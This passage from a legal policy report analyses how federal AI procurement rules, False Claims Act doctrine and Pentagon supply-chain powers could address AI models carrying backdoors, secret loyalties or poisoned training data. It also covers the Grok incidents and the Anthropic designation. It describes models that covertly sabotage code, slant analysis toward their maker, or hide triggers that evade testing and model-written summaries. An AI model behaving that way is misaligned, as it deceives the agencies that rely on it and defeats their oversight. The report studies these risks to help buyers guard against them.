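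The disclosures may be more useful after someone discovers the tampering than before. If an executive orders a secret loyalty built into a model and the company then gives the agency a description of its training that omits this, the agency has a specific, dated and misleading document. The lack of such a document badly weakened Phillip Adams's suit over Dell computers. Agencies therefore have good reason to request the fuller disclosures even if their staff don't expect to learn much from reading them.

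### The materiality label

Under M-26-04, agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract." This wording closely follows the False Claims Act, under which a falsehood is material if it could influence payment. The word "eligibility" also supports a claim of fraudulent inducement, because it suggests the agency would not have bought the model from a supplier that failed to meet the requirement.

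But the memorandum never mentions the Act. Instead, it says the label is meant to help an agency terminate the contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) nonetheless warns suppliers of debarment and liability under the Act. The firm reads the label as applying to the disclosures. On that reading, a supplier that provides a false model card has broken a requirement that the contract calls material, but one whose model gives slanted answers may not have, unless the agency extends the label to the principles themselves.

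Under *Escobar*, such a label is relevant but not decisive. A court would also look at what the government does when it finds a violation. Under the executive order, an agency is supposed to give a supplier reasonable time to fix a problem before it ends the contract and charges the supplier for removing the model. A supplier could therefore argue that the government normally responds to a biased model by asking for a repair, not by refusing payment. That argument is fair for accidental bias but much weaker when the supplier hid the behavior, because the agency could not ask for a repair of something it did not know about.

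### The contractor clause under Executive Order 14398

The White House has written materiality language aimed directly at fraud suits, but for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) rather than AI. Executive Order 14398, signed on March 26, 2026, is the source of the DEI clause that GSA added to its contracts that April. According to the Federal Register's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), the clause's acknowledgment of materiality cites section 3729(b)(4), the False Claims Act provision that defines the term. The order also tells the Attorney General to consider suing violators under the Act and, where practicable, to decide within 60 days whether to take over whistleblowers' suits about federal contracts.

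Agencies had to put the resulting clause into new solicitations from April 24 and into existing contracts by July 24, according to McDermott (2026). Ogletree notes that if a contractor refuses the clause, the agency is supposed to consider ending the contract.

M-26-04 is softer in almost every respect. Agencies "should" use the label, in their own words, and should add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable." The memorandum gives the Attorney General no instructions. A supplier sued over a slanted model could point to the contrast and argue that the White House would have asked for fraud suits over AI bias if it had wanted them. The government could answer that materiality depends on what would influence payment, whether or not anyone planned to sue.

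McGuireWoods' *New Executive Order Targets DEI Practices by Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that even under the stronger clause, materiality depends on the facts of each case, including what the contracting officer knew and did. The firm still expects the acknowledgment to influence how prosecutors, and perhaps judges and juries, view materiality.

Courts may also read such clauses narrowly. On October 14, 2026, federal judge Adam Abelson declined to block Executive Order 14398 while a suit against it continues. He read the order as forbidding only intentional racial or ethnic discrimination that is already illegal, according to *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026). A separate challenge by 19 states is pending. Existing discrimination law gave Abelson a fairly definite meaning to work with, but a judge interpreting the AI principles would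 have much less to go on, because no comparable body of law defines what makes a chatbot partisan.

### Exemptions, self-evaluation and expiry

M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, which are government computer systems for intelligence, military or classified work. It encourages agencies to follow the memorandum for those systems where practicable, and points to separate policies that govern AI in them. A backdoor could do the most damage in these systems, but an agency can leave the new terms out of contracts for them without violating the memorandum. Agencies also don't have to apply the requirements to models they get under a free, open-source license, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administrative work.

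Suppliers largely evaluate themselves. Hickok objects that companies can tune their models to do well on popular tests, and that they benefit from the results. She also quotes the government as saying it has no guardrails for models on its shared platform, USAi, "beyond those provided by our model providers." But M-26-04 describes itself as a complement to M-25-22, so an agency that wants an independent evaluation can still rely on the earlier memorandum.

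Agencies should also avoid making suppliers hand over model weights where practicable. Developers have a good reason to resist, since anyone with the weights can copy the model. But without the weights, an outside auditor can do little more than prompt the model, which has been a poor way to find hidden loyalties. An agency might try to negotiate an inspection on the developer's computers, which would reduce the risk of copying.

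Getting information about a model and proving fraud are both harder when an agency buys through a reseller. M-26-04 accepts that the reseller may have little information about the model, and that the agency may get only what the developer is willing to share. If the reseller passes on a false model card in good faith, the government would bring its fraud case against the developer and would have to show that the developer knew the card would help sell the model to an agency.

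The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director extends it. Contracts that already contain its terms will keep them, and the executive order has no end date. A defendant in a later case might still cite the expiry as evidence that the government never cared much about the requirement.

### The Energy Department's clause

Agencies needed their own contract language to carry out M-26-04, and how they would check compliance was unclear. Federal News Network reported that Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology and procurement executive, generally welcomed the memorandum but asked how agencies would audit a model without an explicit audit policy. By then, 43 agencies had signed up for the cheap AI deals GSA had negotiated. GSA issued its own clause for language models only in the fall of 2026, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

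The Energy Department sent instructions and a model clause to its contracting officers on May 8, 2026, about two months after the deadline. The clause goes further than M-26-04 required. The contractor agrees that compliance with both the principles and the disclosure duties is material and a condition of the government's obligation to pay. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. If a contractor does not fix a violation in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the AI's functions or pursue termination.

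The clause never mentions backdoors or secret loyalties, but several of its terms would help with them:

- By default, the model must not systematically favor any party, ideology or viewpoint. The department could prove a breach of this term without showing that anyone intended the slant, though it would still need to prove knowledge in a fraud case.
- The contractor must document the system's known risks, limitations and failure modes. A developer whose managers know that its coding assistant sabotages government software would break this term by staying silent, and it makes no difference that sabotage isn't ideological.
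- The contractor must give written notice before it makes material changes to such things as training data sources or safety policies, if those changes are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the outputs.
- The contractor must check every year that the model still complies, and must summarize the results if the department asks.

The last two terms help with tampering ordered after the contract is signed, which the theory of fraudulent inducement does not cover. If a chief executive orders a secret loyalty built into the model in June, the company will probably break the contract by failing to give notice. If it then sends a reassuring summary in January, it has made a false statement that the department can quote. A rogue engineer's work is harder to cover, because a company can't easily document a risk or announce a change that only one employee knows about.

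The department's instructions also say contractors must keep audit logs, protect their systems against adversarial manipulation and secure their data pipelines. These requirements deal with tampering more directly than anything in the clause. But they appear only in the instructions, so they may not bind a supplier unless the contracting officer writes them into the contract.

Like M-26-04, the clause excludes national security systems. For now it also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories, so it does not cover much of the department's most sensitive research. Common commercial products in which AI is a minor element may also be exempt, and the department gives Microsoft Office as an example. M-26-04 tells agencies to ask about language models inside other software, but this exemption could leave a gap if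 a supplier adds an AI assistant to one of these products.

### Grok in federal use

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has been the most public test of whether the government will enforce the order. In May 2025 it began telling users of Musk's social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often when they had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and tighten its controls.

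By xAI's account, this was a hidden behavior, since someone added it deliberately and told nobody. People noticed it quickly because it was so clumsy. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to find and delete than a behavior trained into the weights. If that person had trained the same opinion into the model and limited it to conversations with immigration officials, it might have lasted for months. The incident came before the executive order and involved the public chatbot, so it does not by itself show a breach of any federal contract. Under a contract that required neutrality, it would have been a fairly clear violation, although the company could have argued that it did not know.

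In July 2025, users of a new version, Grok 4, saw from its displayed searches that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI then changed the prompt. If that explanation is right, nobody intended the deference, so it falls outside this report's definition of a hidden behavior. Without internal messages or a witness, an agency that saw the same pattern in a model it had bought would have trouble proving that someone intended it.

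The government kept expanding its use of Grok. In May 2025 Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using it more widely to analyze federal data, according to Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*. In July the Pentagon hired xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In September GSA made Grok available to every agency at a nominal price through March 2027. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) says that the Pentagon signed an agreement in February 2026 to give Grok access to classified systems, reportedly despite concerns at the National Security Agency and GSA. M-26-04 would not apply to those systems.

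A coalition led by the advocacy group Public Citizen complained to Vought three times. In August, it argued that Grok's ideological bias and tolerance of hate speech made it incompatible with the president's order (Public Citizen, 2025). In October, it objected to the GSA deal and asked the budget office whether anyone had checked Grok against the order. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) added that Grok had generated sexualized images of women and children. The coalition would have difficulty forcing the government to act because, by its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

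Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the fullest official response at a Senate hearing in September 2025. He called the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model "pretty harsh." When Senator Jacky Rosen confronted him with Grok's antisemitic output, he replied that her examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate." The coalition slightly overstated this reply by presenting it as an official acknowledgment that Grok violated the order. Kratsios was commenting on Rosen's examples, and he told another senator only that a model would violate the order "if" it wasn't truthful or accurate. No agency had tested Grok and announced a finding.

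Public Citizen told Decrypt that the budget office had not replied to the first two letters. In late March 2026, Hickok, whose organization had signed the letters, wrote that the administration still had not acted against Grok. Grok remained available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that more than three million people can use.

### Buying a model after public complaints

A supplier accused of selling a biased model would want to raise this history in court, because under *Escobar*, the government's payment despite knowing of a violation weighs heavily against materiality. The government's handling of Grok compares poorly with its handling of the Zylon vests. Officials refused new orders for the vests once they learned of the failures, but in Grok's case the government signed a new agreement covering every agency after it received the August letter.

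The government can fairly reply that news reports and letters from critics are allegations, and that knowing about an allegation is different from knowing that a supplier broke its contract. In the Dell case, Judge Hogan was similarly cautious about what agencies knew, though he still gave their continued purchases some weight. The GSA deal also predated M-26-04 by three months. Unless someone later added the new terms, payments under it are weak evidence about a contract that calls those terms material. And the complaints were mostly about the public chatbot, which may differ from the version sold to agencies.

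The damage might spread to cases unrelated to xAI. Under *Escobar*, courts also consider how the government usually treats claims of the same type. If the Justice Department sued another developer in 2028 over a hidden political slant, the developer's lawyers would surely demand the government's internal emails about Grok. If those emails showed that officials agreed Grok broke the neutrality requirement and renewed its contract anyway, the requirement would look optional for every developer.

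Officials' tolerance of a chatbot's visible bias would weaken a backdoor case much less, because they did not thereby agree to pay for a coding assistant that someone had built to sabotage their software. A secret loyalty case falls somewhere in between. If a model openly deferred to its owner and agencies kept buying it, the supplier could argue that they had accepted the risk. The government would have to show that it had tolerated only a public quirk, and that nobody had told it about a deliberate effort to influence its decisions.

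An agency that wants to keep a model after credible complaints could test the version it uses, then record whether that version meets the contract and why the agency is still paying for it.

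## The General Services Administration's contract clause on language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for government purchases of AI language models. It took effect on October 19, 2026, after companies objected to two earlier drafts. Most of the clause protects government data, such as the questions officials type into a chatbot. The rest covers how a model should behave and what an agency can do if it doesn't. Both drafts banned suppliers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model. The final clause drops this ban but still requires suppliers to report changes that make a model more biased or less safe, which may be more useful against hidden behaviors than the ban would have been.

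### The two drafts and the final text

GSA proposed the clause on March 6, 2026, as part of an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies use to buy commercial products and services. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to every kind of AI, prohibited foreign AI components, and let the government use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose." Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that contractors objected to all of this and to GSA's reliance on informal rulemaking, and that GSA postponed the clause.

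A second draft followed on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3 and left open whether the agency would adopt the clause by deviation, by formal rulemaking or both. The June draft covered only language models that process government data, and it dropped the license for any lawful purpose. Pullin and colleagues found it stricter than the March draft only in its rules on bias.

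*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text as a class deviation at the end of September. The table compares the provisions that matter most for hidden behavior. Its June column draws on the long quotations in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026), and its last column draws mainly on Will's reporting.

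| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan judgments | Supplier must not "intentionally encode" them | Supplier must not "intentionally introduce or embed" them through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other methods | No ban |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Supplier must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
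| Known biases | Supplier documents them on request, including commercial, political and corrupt interests | Same | Supplier provides documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request; Will does not mention the list of biases |
| Changes that increase bias or weaken safeguards | Notice within 7 days of identifying them | Same | Notice within 7 days |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time | Same, but the government must reveal its methods if it penalizes a supplier for bias | Right to run automated tests survives |
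| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Supplier pays if it ignores a written notice, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Supplier pays up to 25% of the affected order |
| Flowdown | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

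### From a flat ban to reasonable efforts

The June version of the ban would have been well suited to a case about a hidden political slant because it named training-data selection and fine-tuning, the obvious ways for an insider to plant one. The March version was weaker because the phrase introducing the ban required only "commercial efforts," so a supplier could have argued that it had promised only to try.

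The final clause requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. This makes a fraud case harder when the bias is accidental. Suppose a developer notices that its model describes one party's tax plans too favorably, assigns engineers to the problem and fails to fix it. Under the June draft, the developer would have known that its model fell short of the contract, and it might have knowingly made a false claim by sending its next invoice. The developer has arguably complied with the final clause, however, so the government would have to prove that its efforts were unreasonable and that it knew this or recklessly ignored it.

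The change matters much less when the bias is deliberate. A chief executive who orders staff to tilt a model's analysis is preventing objectivity, and no sensible reading of "reasonable efforts" covers that. The executive also knows about the order. Deliberately biasing a model would therefore have broken the June ban, and it also breaks the final duty.

A developer that screened its staff, restricted access to the training data and reviewed changes may have made reasonable efforts even if a rogue engineer got around them. It would then have kept its promise despite delivering a tampered model. Under the June draft, it would have broken the contract, though innocently, and the government could probably have terminated for cause. The softer wording removes that remedy. It has less effect on a False Claims Act case, which would have failed anyway because the developer lacked the required knowledge.

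The new duty is also broader than the ban in one respect. A model that slants its analysis to protect its maker's profits is not partisan, but it fails to prioritize objectivity. The new duty covers a coding assistant that sabotages government software about as poorly as the executive order's principles do.

A supplier might argue in court that concealed partisan judgments are not material to payment, because GSA twice published a ban on them and then removed it. The government could reply that it removed the ban because contractors found its terms vague, not because it was willing to pay for rigged models, and that the executive order on "woke" AI still forbids agencies to buy them. This reply seems strong for a backdoor or a secret loyalty but weaker for a mild political slant, which is the behavior GSA stopped prohibiting. An agency that wants the ban can try to write it into the orders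 it places, as the Energy Department did in its model clause.

### Known biases

The March draft came closest to describing a secret loyalty where it required contractors to provide, on request, documentation of known biases, including "commercial, political, or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements, or fraudulent/corrupt interests." A model that steers officials toward its maker's cloud service has a commercial bias, and one that protects its maker's chief executive has a personal one. If an agency asked for this documentation and the developer listed minor biases but left out the loyalty, the list would be a half-truth much like the therapy bills in *Escobar*.

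The duty had two weaknesses. It applied only if the agency asked, and it covered "existing commercial documentation or disclosures," so a supplier could claim that it had to hand over only what it had already written. A supplier would not disclose a secret loyalty in a document such as a model card. The government's best answer would have been that the documents also had to be sufficient to show compliance with the clause.

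Will reports that contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA cut the list of those principles from the clause. A contractor would presumably have to look them up in the executive order. Whether or not the clause still includes the list of biases, an agency can use its wording to ask a supplier in writing whether anyone trained the model to favor a commercial, political or personal interest. A false answer from someone who knows the truth would be better evidence than anything a supplier implies by submitting an invoice.

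The March and June drafts also required a model to summarize the steps between a question and its answer, including the sources it searched. Users could see Grok 4's searches and so noticed that it relied on Elon Musk's posts. A summary is less likely to expose a loyalty that someone deliberately hid, because the model writes the summary.

### Notice of changes

Under the final clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially increases output bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes the model less truthful or less capable of its intended tasks. Unlike the old ban, this duty does not concern ideology. It could apply if a coding assistant starts writing code with security flaws or loses its training against writing malicious code.

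The duty to report changes, like the notice term in the Energy Department's clause, is most useful against tampering ordered after the contract is signed. If a chief executive orders a secret loyalty trained into the model in June, the company has a week to report the change. If it doesn't, and sends its July invoice for the same named model, the government can point to a specific product, a broken requirement and a misleading omission, but it would still have to prove that the requirement was material. The two drafts also required the notice to describe the purpose of the change and how the contractor had evaluated it. A company that reported the June update but called it a routine improvement would have made an express false statement.

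The duty covers changes, so it does not apply if the model had already been tampered with when the agency first received it. The developer and the agency could also disagree about whether a well-made backdoor is a material change. If a model writes flawed code for only one agency, its average performance across all customers barely drops, and the developer could say that nothing material changed. The agency would fairly answer that the change was material to the one customer it targeted.

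A contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. In June the duty had covered "any known non-adherence," however minor. The 72-hour duty partly fills a gap in the older duty to report fraud, which does not cover tampering as such. But under the softer rule on accuracy, if one engineer planted a bias despite the company's reasonable efforts to prevent it, the company might decide that it had not violated the clause and had nothing to report within 72 hours. The agency would then depend mainly on the seven-day duty, which would help only if the company had found the change.

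The March draft also required the contractor, before replacing a model, to make a reasonable effort to give the agency access to the old and new versions together, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, writes that the final clause still combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer, and recommends that private companies adopt the same combination. An agency could put the same thousand requests to both versions and compare the responses, which is easier than deciding whether a single model is biased. This comparison would still miss a backdoor whose trigger was not among the requests.

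### Testing and suspension

All three texts let the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. The March draft, the most detailed, let the government test the system as configured for government users, at any time and with its own benchmarks. The contractor had to supply the testing tools, and the government did not have to share its questions.

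Secret questions improve on the certification test that eClinicalWorks passed by typing the sixteen required drug codes into its software, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. Testing the version that officials use also matters, because a company could otherwise submit a clean model and deliver a doctored one. But the March draft gave the government no right to inspect the model's weights or training data, so a planted loyalty could still go undetected.

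Testing also carries a legal risk for the government. If a test exposes a slant, the agency has actual knowledge of it, and the supplier can cite any later payment as evidence that the slant was not material.

The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time." In the drafts, suspension lasted until the supplier had dealt with performance issues, so a supplier could have disputed whether there were any. Now an agency that has received a tip from a whistleblower but cannot yet reproduce the behavior can suspend use before it investigates.

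The March draft let an agency suspend use of a model but had no provision for withholding payment during the suspension. An agency that suspends a model but keeps paying for it creates conflicting evidence about whether a violation was material. Because the broad wording allows an agency to suspend a model for any reason or none, the suspension also proves little about a particular violation unless an official recorded the reason at the time.

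### The 25% cap

If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the model. GSA now caps this liability at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, so a supplier with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000. The March draft had no cap, and the June draft left the cap blank for each contracting officer to fill in. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, said the blank made it impossible for bidders to judge their risk.

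The cap may be too low for some of the models that agencies use most. GSA has negotiated nominal prices with several AI companies, and a quarter of such a price would not pay for a few hours of a technician's work. Removing a model that thousands of officials rely on could be expensive, particularly if someone has to check the code it wrote.

The cap limits what a supplier owes for removal under the contract. It should not limit damages under the False Claims Act, although an agency that paid almost nothing for a license may have trouble showing a large loss.

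### Which companies have to comply

The March draft dealt with resellers by making the contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even if that company was not a subcontractor. The June draft replaced this with separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. According to Alston & Bird, developers design and train models, operators host them and integrators adapt them to particular uses. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the terms would reach companies that might not be parties to the government's contract.

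BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers, arguing that most service providers could not comply. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, instead wanted the clause not to apply to developers. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, as quoted by Will.

Nvidia's view largely prevailed. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. This definition is sensible for protecting data, because a company that never receives any can't leak it, but it is poorly suited to hidden behaviors, which depend on who trained the model. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, it handles the data and the clause applies. If it licenses a copy to a reseller that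 runs the model, the developer may never handle the data. In that case, no term of the clause binds the developer, even though it is the only company able to plant a secret loyalty in the model.

A fraud case built on the clause could fail because the reseller, not the developer, made the promises. If the reseller tried honestly to keep them, its invoices may not be false. The government could still argue that a sabotaged model is like a gun that doesn't shoot, or that the developer lied to the reseller in its documentation, but either argument would be weaker than one based on a broken contract term.

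Where the clause applies, a contractor can show compliance by passing the terms on, collecting attestations from subcontractors, and documenting its own checks. The attestations could matter most because they would again give investigators a signed statement to compare with the facts, after the White House dropped its standard secure-software form in January 2026. If a developer's chief executive signs one after ordering a hidden bias, the attestation is a false record that helps the reseller get paid. An attestation is much less useful when the person who signs it knows nothing about the tampering. The June draft required a signature from someone "with appropriate authority," which in a large company may mean a contracts manager who has never met the people training the model.

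The contractor must use "best efforts" to check its AI subcontractors. A reseller that asks reasonable questions and gets false answers should be safe under the False Claims Act, but one that receives a credible warning about a model and keeps selling it without asking anything might be reckless.

GSA does not require contractors to pass on the rules about foreign control for "fully open" models, whose code, weights and training data are all public. The exemption does not cover "open-weight" models, whose developers publish only the weights. GSA may think outsiders can inspect a fully open model for themselves. Public training data does help, but reviewers can miss poisoned examples in it, as the Phantom Transfer attack shows.

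### Objections and support

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made the most detailed case against the June draft. It mainly objected that GSA had written rules for companies that build models and applied those rules to companies that only use or resell models. These contractors cannot see the training data or the internal testing. They often learn of a change to a model only from the developer's release notes, so the coalition wanted notice duties limited to changes that a contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. It added that the large developers offer standard terms that nobody can negotiate and do not sign attestations for individual customers.

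It also argued that no current model could meet an absolute duty to be truthful, since all models sometimes invent facts. It said that "neutral" and "ideological dogmas" were subjective terms that different officials would apply differently. It asked for objective tests, 30 or 60 days to fix problems, and liability only for a contractor's own acts.

These are fair points about accidental bias and honest resellers, but some of the proposed solutions would do little about tampering. The coalition wanted contractors to be able to rely on a developer's published security certifications, but like the old secure-software form, these don't cover tampering by insiders. It also proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of approved companies, which would help a great deal. A developer on that list would have made its promises directly to the government,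 so it would matter much less who resold the model.

Other contractors raised similar objections. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed several of the June revisions but called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. After the final text appeared, the Alliance for Digital Innovation acknowledged many improvements but said some terms could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

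The final clause also has supporters, several of whom like it because GSA removed so much. "Hallelujah," Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will about GSA's removal of most references to unbiased AI principles. She considers the requirement unworkable both technically and as a contract term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final terms a stronger foundation for protecting government data. GSA says it listened to the comments, cut duplicate paperwork and made the duties clearer.

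Anex-Ries still worries that an administration could read the accuracy duty broadly and use it to push suppliers toward its own politics. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, finds it hard to object to tests for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. If officials use a vague term to punish suppliers whose models express opinions the officials dislike, suppliers accused of fraud will more easily persuade judges that the term is political and that breaking it is not fraud.

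### Purchases the clause does not cover

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which the language model is a material feature and handles government data. It expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, so a supplier that adds an AI assistant to office software can now less easily avoid the rules.

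Several kinds of purchase remain outside:

- AI that is not a language model, such as a system that recognizes faces or flags suspicious tax returns. The March draft would have covered these, and someone could plant a backdoor in either.
- Products whose language-model features the government neither requires nor uses, and which do not process its data.
- AI that a contractor uses internally, if the government never receives or accesses it.
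- Contracts that other agencies sign without going through GSA, unless they choose to adopt similar terms.

The exemption for internal use is the most worrying. Suppose a defense contractor's programmers use a backdoored coding assistant to write a logistics system for an agency. The agency receives the system with its security flaws but does not receive the assistant, so the clause does not apply to the assistant. Pullin and colleagues warned that the June draft might cover a contractor that used a language model internally to prepare its work, and contractors wanted that changed. The contracting officer can bring such a tool under the clause by identifying it in the contract. This seems worth doing whenever a contractor will use AI to write software for a sensitive system.

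### The sales schedule and formal rulemaking

Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA issued it, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, 2026, through an update called Refresh 34, and to hold a webinar for contractors on October 26. The date a particular contract received the clause matters in a fraud case, because an invoice sent before then could not have violated it.

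GSA (2026) told its staff, in an April version of the memo that later included the clause, to follow the text of its deviations instead of the published regulation. The deviation remains GSA's policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment. GSA had announced no dates when it issued the clause, and in late November Zava described the rulemaking as still to come.

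## The Pentagon's supply-chain powers and the Anthropic designation

The White House rules on buying language models exempt national security systems, but the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from those systems because somebody might sabotage the supplier's product, without showing that anybody has. In 2026 it used this power to designate Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about what the military could use Claude for. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with anything. One federal court struck down the designation, and another upheld a parallel one under a different statute.

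### Who counts as an adversary

Congress passed the older of the two statutes, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010. The computer industry had spread around the world, and Congress worried that a supplier might slip malicious code into military systems, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of the rulings in the Anthropic case. *Section 3252* defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it.

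A coding assistant with a backdoor fits this definition well, because the backdoor is an unwanted function that somebody introduced maliciously. A system with a secret loyalty that slants its intelligence reports fits a little less clearly, since it still produces reports, but the Pentagon could fairly argue that a report is degraded if it is written to serve somebody else's interests.

The statute doesn't define "adversary." Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements," which suggests foreigners but could include an American. The adversary also doesn't have to be the supplier. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer at an honest American developer, the service is the adversary, and the Pentagon can exclude the developer's model because the service has a way to subvert it. The case is harder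 if an engineer acts alone or a chief executive trains a model to be loyal to himself, because a court would have to accept that an American with private motives can be a hostile element. It probably would if there were evidence of covert sabotage.

The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, mostly avoids this problem. Its exclusion power, in 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so it can apply to an American engineer or executive. Civilian agencies can use it too. The Act also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that can recommend wider exclusions and that issued its initial rule in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Supply Chain Risk Management*.

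### Procedure, secrecy and review

Before the Secretary of Defense excludes a supplier under section 3252, the Pentagon has to:

- obtain a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence and a joint recommendation from other senior officials
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
- notify committees of Congress, and explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work.

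Section 4713 has similar steps but also normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond. An agency can postpone both for an urgent national security reason. The supplier has 60 days from the notice to ask the D.C. Circuit for review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Secrecy can make an exclusion very hard to contest. Under a standard defense clause, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), the government may rely on non-public information. If the Secretary formally limits disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion under section 3252, the statute also bars the supplier from challenging it in a bid protest or in federal court. These restrictions make sense when an explanation would tell a foreign intelligence service how the Pentagon caught it, but they are much harder to justify when the accusation is wrong, because the developer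 can't rebut evidence it has never seen.

Section 3252 covers technology that the Pentagon buys for a national security system, including some that contractors use, but the regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract." A coding assistant that a contractor's programmers chose might therefore fall outside the statute, even if they used it to write software for a weapon.

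### Exclusion compared with a fraud suit

Suppose an engineer tells the Pentagon that a colleague poisoned a model's training data, and nobody can yet reproduce the behavior. A fraud suit could take years, and the government would have to prove a false claim, knowledge and materiality. The Pentagon could exclude the developer within weeks based on the tip, because an exclusion doesn't require that proof. It could also exclude the developer as a subcontractor, which matters when the model reaches the military through a reseller.

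But an exclusion recovers no money, so the developer keeps what the government has already paid, and the engineer who came forward gets no share. A section 3252 exclusion also does not remove the same model from civilian agencies. The government may therefore want to pursue a fraud case as well. The exclusion could help that case by showing that officials refuse to buy products they think somebody has subverted, which would be useful evidence of materiality, like the halt to new orders for Zylon vests. It would be less useful if officials had excluded the supplier for a different reason.

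### The dispute over permitted uses

Before 2026, the Pentagon's records contained no sign that it considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, had signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Defense Secretary Pete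 Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include "any lawful use" language.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

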